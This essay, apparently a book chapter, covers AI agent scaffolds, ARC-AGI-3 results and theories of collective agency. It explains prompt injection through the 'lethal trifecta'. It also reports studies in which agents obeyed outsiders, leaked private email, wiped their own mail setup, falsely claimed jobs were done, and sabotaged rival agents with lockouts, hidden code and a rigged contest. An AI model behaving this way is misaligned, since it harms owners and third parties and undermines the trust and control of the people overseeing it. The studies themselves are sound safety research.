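Suppose someone asks an agent to count how many party guests want a vegetarian meal and email the number to the caterer. Sixty guests have replied by email.

1. The scaffold sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools for searching mail, reading it, saving notes and sending messages.
2. The model returns a line of text in a fixed format, which names the search tool and the words "summer party".
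3. The scaffold recognises the format, checks that the owner allows searches, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model asks to read the messages in batches. It works out what each guest wants, including one who eats fish but no meat, and saves a running count.
5. The conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once, so the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary.
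6. The model asks to send the caterer a message ordering 14 vegetarian meals. The owner's settings require approval for outgoing mail, so the scaffold waits for a click.
7. The scaffold sends the message and reports success. The model replies that the job is done and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

| Part | What it contributes | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the replies and picks each step | Nothing would use the tools |
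| Loop | Returns each result to the model | The model would answer before seeing any replies |
| Tools | Reach the mailbox and the caterer | The owner would have to copy the emails in and the answer out |
| Memory | Keeps the count when early messages drop out | The model might lose count or start again |
| Permission check | Holds back a message until the owner approves it | The agent could do more, with less protection |

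A patient owner could replace the scaffold here by copying text back and forth. The model provides all the understanding of what guests eat. The scaffold provides access to the mailbox and a record of the work so far, and that record can matter a great deal on longer tasks.

### The same model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without stated rules or goals. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover what each action does. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical person takes, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people do.

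Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted setup gives no hints about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two setups differ for GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor. The standard setup carries forward only the notes GPT-6 Astra chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps its private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

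These two changes nearly removed the need for long reasoning. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including the one labelled "none". At that level the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain.

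OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own later tests support the same conclusion.

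Other scaffolds change how the model works through a task. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against all the model's observations so far, and use it to plan moves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds that revise themselves. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting updates in scaffolds of this kind.

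| Model | Change to the scaffold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Keeps reasoning between moves | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning, summarises history | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adapter for Google's models | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | Keeps reasoning, summarises history | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | Schema instead of the standard setup | 13.3% | 95.4% |
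| Claude Opus 4.8* | Revises its memory, skills and tools | 43.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra* | Revises its memory, skills and tools | 21.1% | 38.2% |

(An asterisk marks scores on the public games, which anyone building a scaffold can study in advance.)

Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun the games on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Selecting results this way would normally inflate a score, but *Schema* (2026), the paper on the same scaffold, reports that the model cleared every level at maximum effort with 63% as many actions as the human baseline.

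The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 and its score in the standard setup is a difference between two scaffolds. The standard setup is a scaffold too, because the model couldn't play at all without some kind of loop. Part of the gap also comes from the standard setup taking away the model's earlier reasoning, since OpenAI says it trains its models to work with that reasoning available.

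In the last two rows of the table, the same change added 34 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score and 17 to GPT-5.6 Terra's, but it multiplied both scores by about 1.8. If model and scaffold multiply each other's effect, neither accounts for a fixed share of the score, which is another reason not to divide the credit between them. Two models are too few to establish a rule, however.

Scaffolds matter much less on some other tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 programming tasks in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code. Removing the file-editing tools, or using a year-older release of Claude Code, changed the number of tasks passed by at most one. With the older release, the model passed 34 of the 45 tasks (95% confidence interval 61% to 86%), so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The scaffold probably matters less here than in the games because the files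 preserve the state of the work. The model can reread them, and it can edit them by typing commands if it has no editing tool.

A scaffold can also make a good model fail. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build scaffolds, the model GLM 5.3 scored 0.435 in one scaffold and 0.094 in another. Two runs in the second scaffold failed in the same way. The model's request for a tool was cut off, the scaffold copied the broken request into the conversation, and the company serving the model then rejected every later message that contained it. Keeping a full record and rejecting malformed requests are both reasonable rules, but together they prevented the runs from recovering after a single broken request.

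### A chemistry agent from 2023

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) describes Coscientist, an early system of this kind built by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues. Its planner, GPT-4, could search the web, run code, look up equipment manuals and send instructions to laboratory machines.

The researchers gave the system a set of ingredients and asked it to carry out two standard reactions. It found suitable conditions online, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that measures out liquids. The program used the wrong command for a heating device, so the system consulted the manual and corrected the command. People carried the plates between machines but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had worked.

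Neither GPT-4 nor the robot could have done this alone, because GPT-4 can't move a liquid and the robot can't choose a reaction. But Coscientist is only weak evidence that narrow parts can combine into something that plans, because GPT-4 did all the planning and a chemist following its written instructions could have done the robot's work.

Since then, scaffolds have become ordinary products. Reid and colleagues name Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, which connects a model of the user's choice to chat services, files, memory and scheduled jobs. Small models also benefit. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder credits many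 complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component.

### Three permissions that are risky together

For the party task, the agent needed permission to read private mail, read text written by outsiders, and send messages. Each permission sounds harmless on its own. Simon Willison, a programmer, called the combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

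The language model receives the owner's request and the guests' emails as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions in an email. An outsider may therefore be able to direct the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

Removing any one permission breaks the path:

| The agent lacks | What an outsider could still do |
|---|---|
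| Private data | Misdirect the agent, but there are no secrets to take |
| Outsiders' text | Nothing directly, though the agent may still make mistakes |
| A way to send | Mislead the agent, but the data stays where it is |

This is another conjunctive dependency, like the two files that together identified patients. Someone who approves permissions one at a time could approve all three without seeing a dangerous request.

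The third permission is hard to recognise. Even a tool that only opens web pages sends data out, because each request goes to somebody else's computer. Owners may be reluctant to give up any of the three, since an assistant that can't read incoming mail isn't much help with a mailbox. For the party, the owner could restrict outgoing mail to the caterer's address, or read the message before approving it. Approval works well for one short email, but less well when an agent asks for it a hundred times a day.

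### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six OpenClaw agents with this kind of access in February 2026. Four ran the open model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on their own isolated machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

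The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems and wasted computing resources. Some reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. The researchers also documented impersonation, unsafe practices that spread between agents, and attacks the agents resisted.

The clearest example of risky permissions involved an agent called Jarvis. The researchers had planted invented personal details in its owner's email. Jarvis refused to give an outsider the social security number in one email, but sent the whole email when the outsider asked for it, including the number, bank account and medical details. Another agent, Ash, gave an outsider a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person.

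These leaks required a model that would give an email to somebody who had no right to it. A tester could have found that flaw with one model and a made-up mailbox, but it could cause a leak only when the model was combined with private mail, a channel open to outsiders and a way to reply.

In another case, a researcher who didn't own Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher kept pressing and approved a drastic alternative, Ash wiped its own mail setup and announced success, but the email was still on the mail company's server. The owner had to reinstall everything. A model in a chat window could have suggested the same poor solution but not carried it out. The missing tool also contributed, because an agent that could delete one email would have had less reason to wipe the whole setup.

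The looping case depended most on interaction. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They continued for about an hour, designing a protocol for coordinating agents that nobody had requested, and then stopped by themselves. One agent following that instruction alone would have had no messages to answer. Still, the loop was a deliberate test, and both agents were doing what they had been told.

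The setup was more exposed than a careful owner's would be, because it went against OpenClaw's security advice to deny untrusted people access through channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and didn't try to estimate how often they do. We can't tell from their cases how the same models would have behaved without one part of the scaffold.

### Does the scaffold create the agency?

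A scaffold makes a language model an agent in one sense, because a model without a loop can't pursue a goal over many steps. But if the scaffold alone were enough, a good one should turn almost any capable model into an agent, and using a better model should make little difference.

OpenClaw lets an agent act without being asked by waking it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and by running jobs at set times. An agent could use either feature to work through a long project. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents very rarely did so, and usually asked people for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. *Tycho* (2026) describes a similar result with a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 that let models call a helper to build a working program of each game. Two Claude models called the helper once over twelve runs.

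Better models have also greatly raised scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. According to *Tycho*, the best score rose from 0.51% in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, to 81.2% in November, with Claude Fable 5.2. How much a model gains from a different scaffold depends on what the model can do with it. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from Schema only because it could write and correct programs that described the games.

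Much of this ability comes from training. Reid and colleagues point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as fixing code so that it passes a test. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to success. A model trained this way has learned to plan, choose tools and recover from errors before any customer connects it to a scaffold. Programming suits the method because mistakes show up quickly. Reid and colleagues think agents struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the work.

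Coscientist is better evidence for the scaffold's role because its model, GPT-4, dates from before developers put so much effort into this training. But GPT-4 was a general model that could already write a plan when asked.

The boundary between model and scaffold has also become less clear. When ARC Prize's scaffold gave GPT-6 Astra an empty workspace for running its own code, the model built its own tools there, first a program for finding its way through a maze, then others for combat and for predicting how guards moved.

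So a language model in a scaffold is a poor example of limited parts adding up to an agent, because the model already has most of the relevant ability and mainly lacks access and a lasting record. The scaffold still matters for safety. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the standard setup but clears every level with different software around it. A low score in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence of what a model can't do, because anyone with access to the model can build another scaffold.

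## When does a group of programs count as one agent?

When a language model uses tools, it picks every step, so it is clear what is acting. When several programs each pick their own steps, the group may have a goal that none of its members has, or it may have no goal at all. This matters for preventing harm, because a group that pursues a goal may get around an obstacle that would stop a group without one.

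### Dennett's test

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it. We can assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. On his view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires.

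Suppose a woman answers the phone and says, "You're coming home early? And bringing the boss to dinner?", then asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Dennett imagines Martians who make the same prediction by tracking every particle between the office and the house. They would need far more information, and they would miss a real pattern, which is that the caller could take another road or use another shop and still arrive with the wine.

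The test also applies to groups. We often predict what a company will do by assuming it wants profit, without knowing who in the company decides.

### Accounts that ask for more

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter test. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises their argument that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members need not share the group's beliefs or aims.

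*Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives an example of how a group and its members can disagree. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

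Each judge's views are consistent, but the views held by a majority contradict one another. If the court votes on each of the two grounds and derives its decision from those votes, it refuses a retrial, although two of the three judges favour one.

The example also shows how treating a group as one mind can mislead. Judge A could get the retrial by voting insincerely that the confession was forced, since Judge B's vote would then make a majority. To predict that vote, we need to know what Judge A wants, and we can't learn that from the court's record of beliefs.

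Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the members' acquiescence, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Two pricing programs would fail this test because they have no spokesman, even if they were very good at keeping prices high together. Dennett's test is more useful for predicting harm, while these richer accounts are better suited to questions about responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) considers whether a group or an AI system could itself be to blame for what it does.

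The two approaches also overlap. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List defends ascribing beliefs and aims to groups partly because good social science often requires it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's account to advanced AI and conjectures that many future agents could form a fully automated corporation with aims distinct from their own, by design or through market forces.

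### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic methods are a simple case of two programs that together seem to have a goal neither has alone. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts the reward for each possible action.

| | What it chooses | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An action | Q(A), the critic's score for that action |
| Critic | A score for every action | −(R − Q(A))², the accuracy of its prediction |
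| The pair, seen as one agent | An action | R, the reward |

Suppose such a pair steers a warehouse robot that can go left or right. Going left leads to a well-stocked shelf 20% of the time, and going right 70% of the time. The robot earns a reward of one point with probability 0.9 at a well-stocked shelf and 0.1 at a poorly stocked one. An accurate critic scores left at 0.26 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and right at 0.66, so the robot goes right.

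Suppose someone then moves the stock so that going left leads to a well-stocked shelf 90% of the time. Once the critic has learned this, it scores left at 0.82 and the robot turns left. We could have predicted both choices by assuming that the robot seeks reward, without knowing that it contained a critic. But an actor with a frozen critic would have kept going right, and a critic alone cannot move the robot.

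In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use this case to explain a puzzle they credit to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If a diagram of causes and effects treats only the critic as an agent, a standard method for reading incentives off the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence which shelf the robot reaches. That is wrong, since the robot chooses its direction to reach the better shelf. Kenton and colleagues suggested a simpler diagram with a single reward-seeking agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that this diagram is legitimate.

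The proof assumes that the critic's scores are right for both directions, but training doesn't penalize the critic for wrongly scoring a direction that the actor never takes. If the critic always scored left at zero, the robot might keep going right after somebody moved the stock, and the pair would not be seeking reward. In practice, the actor has to try both directions now and then so that training can correct the critic's scores.

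The pair seeks reward only because the critic also treats the actor's choice as fixed. When a reward arrives with probability p, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). With the original stock, that is 0.19 for left and 0.22 for right. A critic that could predict the actor's reaction would therefore make smaller errors by giving right a falsely low score, so that the robot went left and earned less.

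### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Jørgensen and colleagues express Dennett's idea mathematically with causal games, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events, the scores that agents try to raise, and the influences between them. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, and the shelf's mechanism is the probability of each direction. One mechanism can depend on another, as the actor's policy depends on the critic's scores.

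A simple model is a faithful stand-in for a detailed one if two procedures give the same result:

1. Change some mechanisms in the detailed model, work out what happens, and translate the outcome into the terms of the simple model.
2. Translate the change first, then work out what happens in the simple model.

In symbols, P(τ(V); y) = P(V\*; ω(y)). Here V stands for the detailed variables, V\* for the simple ones and y for the change, while τ translates outcomes and ω translates changes. The equation must hold for every change that ω can translate, and also when nobody changes anything. The simple model is a "strong" stand-in if every possible setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

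A decision-maker counts as an agent relative to a goal and a standard of rationality. It is an agent if its policy meets the standard under every setting of the other mechanisms. The main standard is best response, meaning that no other policy would get a higher expected score with everything else unchanged. A non-trivial agent must also respond differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

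A group is therefore a collective agent if a faithful simple model replaces its members with one decision-maker that meets this definition. Together, the actor and critic count as one, with reward as their goal, although neither maximises reward on its own.

Programs that share a goal do not always count as one agent. Suppose two programs each choose plan X or plan Y, and they share a score of 2 if both choose Y, 1 if both choose X and 0 otherwise. If both have chosen X, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick Y, so the pair is not a collective agent under best response, where each program picks its best option given the other's current choice. It would be one if each program assumed the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then pick Y.

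### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result that rules out agency in some groups. It has three conditions:

1. The simple model is a strong stand-in for the detailed one.
2. The translation never merges different inputs to the group's decision into one.
3. Each member that the decision stands for has a mechanism that stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

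If all three hold, the group's decision is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

The proof takes any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. By the first condition, each setting can be produced by some change to the detailed model. The members' rules are fixed, so they respond to any input in the same way in both settings. Because the translation never maps two different inputs to the same one, the group's decision also responds in the same way. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently for at least one pair of settings, so the group is not a non-trivial agent.

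The condition about merged inputs is needed because losing detail about the inputs can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. Suppose a program always charges $5 on weekdays and $8 at weekends. If the simple model did not distinguish weekdays from weekends, the average price would rise whenever weekends became more common, and the program would seem to have changed its policy.

This result excludes less than it may seem to. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. They note that a trained program is usually not an agent by itself, because its policy is frozen. Its training process is one, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. But a frozen chess program still counts as an agent under Dennett's test, because assuming that it plays to win predicts its moves so well. A group of language models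 with fixed weights could also meet all three conditions and still pursue a goal through a long conversation, if the modeller counts everything they read along the way as input.

### Voting countries

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to show that the test can produce numbers. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, up to a point, but lose as the world total rises. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute if every citizen acted in their own interest.

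They then tried to predict these levels with a model that treats each country as a single agent with one set of preferences. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences change the country's, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
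|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit. The citizens' preferences then add up to one function of the same form, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The 95% is mainly a check that the method works. The median vote is better evidence, because nothing guaranteed that a single set of preferences would predict its results.

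When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the model does worse than the baseline. Much of this error probably comes from the random choice, since the baseline's error is also nearly four times as large as under the other rules. In any single draw, the country acts exactly like the chosen citizen, so it has a clear goal, but that goal isn't stable from one draw to the next.

These experiments used no language models. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target.

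Riedl tested, among other things, whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did when their separate contributions were added up. Groups with plain instructions showed signs of such joint structure, but the agents' guesses did not fit together well. The agents settled into stable, complementary roles only after Riedl gave each one a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. Changing the prompts alone can therefore make a group more unified, but this is not evidence that a group can acquire a goal of its own, because every agent had been told to hit the target.

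### Pricing programs, markets and recommenders

To apply the test to the systems covered so far, we name a possible goal, change something, and see whether the group still acts to achieve it.

| System | Possible group goal | Change | Evidence for the goal | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pricing programs | The highest joint profit | Raise one firm's costs | Sales move to the cheaper firm | Each firm protects its own share |
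| A market | The largest total gain from trade | Remove some of the traders | The others still make every trade that benefits both sides | Such trades stop |
| A recommender and its users | Users who are easier to predict | Block the topic that made them predictable | The same shift happens through another topic | The shift stops |

The Q-learning programs failed the test in the first row because they favoured the firm with higher costs. A shared goal that gives extra weight to that firm would fit this result, but the fit would be evidence of a goal only if the same weights also predicted what the programs did after the next change in costs. Once the programs stop learning and their tables are frozen, they can punish a price cut but can't adapt to new costs, so they may fall under the result about fixed members.

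A market can come closer to passing the test. In the textbook model of perfect competition, self-interested buyers and sellers make the same trades that a planner would choose to maximise their total gain, much as citizens' preferences add up to a single function under the voting rule. The flash crash is evidence that a real market under stress does not have this goal, since some sellers got a cent for shares that other buyers wanted at close to the normal price moments later. Attributing a goal of falling to the market would not have worked either, because it recovered within minutes.

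A recommender's own goal is easy to confuse with a goal of the recommender and its users together. Some researchers have proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past clicks. People's reactions to recommendations then shape the model and, through it, the recommender's policy, so the recommender may still influence its users in a goal-directed way.

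That would be a goal of the recommender and its training process. The users are more like the shelves in the warehouse example, which affect the robot's choices but don't help make them. To count as part of a collective agent, users would have to change their own behaviour in ways that kept the group moving toward the same result. The field experiments on Facebook and X changed what people saw, but they didn't block one route to a result and check whether the group found another, so they can't show whether users do this.

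### Does any behaviour fit some goal?

Dennett uses the lectern in a lecture room to illustrate this objection. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and could then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that the lectern doesn't qualify because the story doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't already predict without it.

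MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify that power in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. Giving each direction a 50% chance scores −0.69. A prediction that assumes the mouse seeks cheese but sometimes errs scores −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always found the cheese, and it can't be above zero for any system if the outcome is one the system can't affect.

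This measure doesn't fully answer the objection, because it depends on which goal we test for. A mouse that always turns right scores zero for seeking cheese but the full 0.69 for wanting to be on the right. The definition of a non-trivial agent has a similar gap. If a goal rates every outcome equally, every policy is a best response to it. A program that changed its behaviour at random whenever its surroundings changed would therefore count as a non-trivial agent with that goal.

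The remedy is to name the goal first and then test it in a new situation. *Grokking the intentional stance* proposes that a model of a system's goals should also have to predict behaviour in circumstances nobody has yet observed. For example, moving the cheese in a maze would show whether a mouse is seeking the cheese or always turns right.

### Does the label add anything?

A different objection is that calling a group an agent adds nothing to a full account of causes. Anyone who knows the rules of both the actor and the critic can calculate everything the robot will do.

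*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that talk of goals is worthwhile when it connects behaviours that have no simpler explanation in common. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that it wants food connects them and helps us predict what it will do next. By this standard, the two booksellers on Amazon had no group goal worth mentioning, because two multiplications explain their whole price spiral. Nor was there one in the San Francisco blackout, where the queue for remote helpers explains what happened.

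The actor and critic are a different case. Critics with very different internal workings would lead the robot to the same shelf, as long as their scores were accurate, and "it seeks reward" would describe the robot with any of them. Using this description also corrected a mistake about the robot's incentives that came from analysing the wrong diagram. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a model with a collective agent is useful when nobody can see inside the members, or when calculating every member's choice would take too long.

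They suggest using their test on AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. The method depends on the models being real opponents. If the models worked together towards something other than the truth, each might still look like a normal debater, so the judge would need to know whether the pair was acting as one agent.

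## What have groups of AI agents done in tests and in the world?

Most groups of AI agents in recent experiments consist of copies of one general language model. Each copy is narrow only because it was given a narrow task, so when a group succeeds at something difficult, a single copy with more time might have succeeded too.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no cases of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and no collective agent of any kind that posed an obvious risk. Seventeen months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company. Experiments from around the same time help explain how much of the agents' behaviour depended on being in a group.

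### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, the company ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. All the agents used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

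| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens (word fragments) produced | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Core directories |

The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but they did about four times as much work and could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Roughly half of the 266 flaws they found were outside the core directories. Excluding those lowers their rate to about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Anthropic could also have let a single agent search anywhere, so that freedom wasn't an advantage of working as a group.

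Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The coordinating agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. A coordinating group that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

This job is easy to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, where each part depends on others. The games were bad whichever model the agents used, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of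 theirs, mainly by avoiding files that other agents were editing. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group to write short stories on any subject, several agents in several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

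The same tendency does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that tried 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Trying often is a reasonable way for one agent to get its job accepted, but it fails when every copy of the agent does it.

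Copies of a model can also mishandle the same instructions. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that if something in a shared workspace leads one copy to misbehave, other copies that read it are likely to do the same. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

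Anthropic's agents usually had the same model, scaffold and instructions, which makes identical choices more likely. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

### Facts that only one member has

A group can also do worse than one of its members would with all the group's information. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents had further facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. For example, all four might know that one candidate has more experience, while only one knows that this candidate was fired for fraud.

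A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. The agents either kept the decisive fact to themselves or gave way when the others seemed to agree, as people often do in similar experiments.

The researchers chose cases in which the shared facts were misleading, so these figures don't measure how often groups of agents go wrong in general. They show that how well a model does alone can be a poor guide to how well four copies of it do together, even when the four have all the necessary facts between them.

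Telling agents to trust one another more wouldn't be a safe remedy. In another test, an agent made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that always believed a lone dissenter would do better in the hiring example but could easily be misled by the lying source in this test.

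### Agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in actual use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about the others. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised harmful code as someone else's.

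The outcome depended on the model. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or didn't end within the four hours. Agents that made peace often cleaned up their harmful code, apologised and asked for a person to step in. One running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," meaning a hidden program it had left running.

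More capable models weren't always less aggressive. Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between their programming languages. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up their assigned tasks.

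Each order was harmless alone, and a test with one agent would have shown it only rewriting a program. But each agent was already disposed to commit sabotage, and a tester could have found this by having a simple script repeatedly undo a single agent's work.

### Organisations of agents compared with one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model working alone and as an organisation of agents. In each of the twelve tasks, behaving badly could improve business results. In ten, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, and each was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. For instance, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, and the real case involved discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender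 and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

In the consultancy, agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and they emailed each other. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine their discussion before writing, so that role-playing alone wouldn't explain a difference. A language model then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Claude's published constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

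With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation. Some of this gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common when the model worked alone. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals, without being told which kind of system had written them, also preferred the single agent's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the organisation's 0.38.

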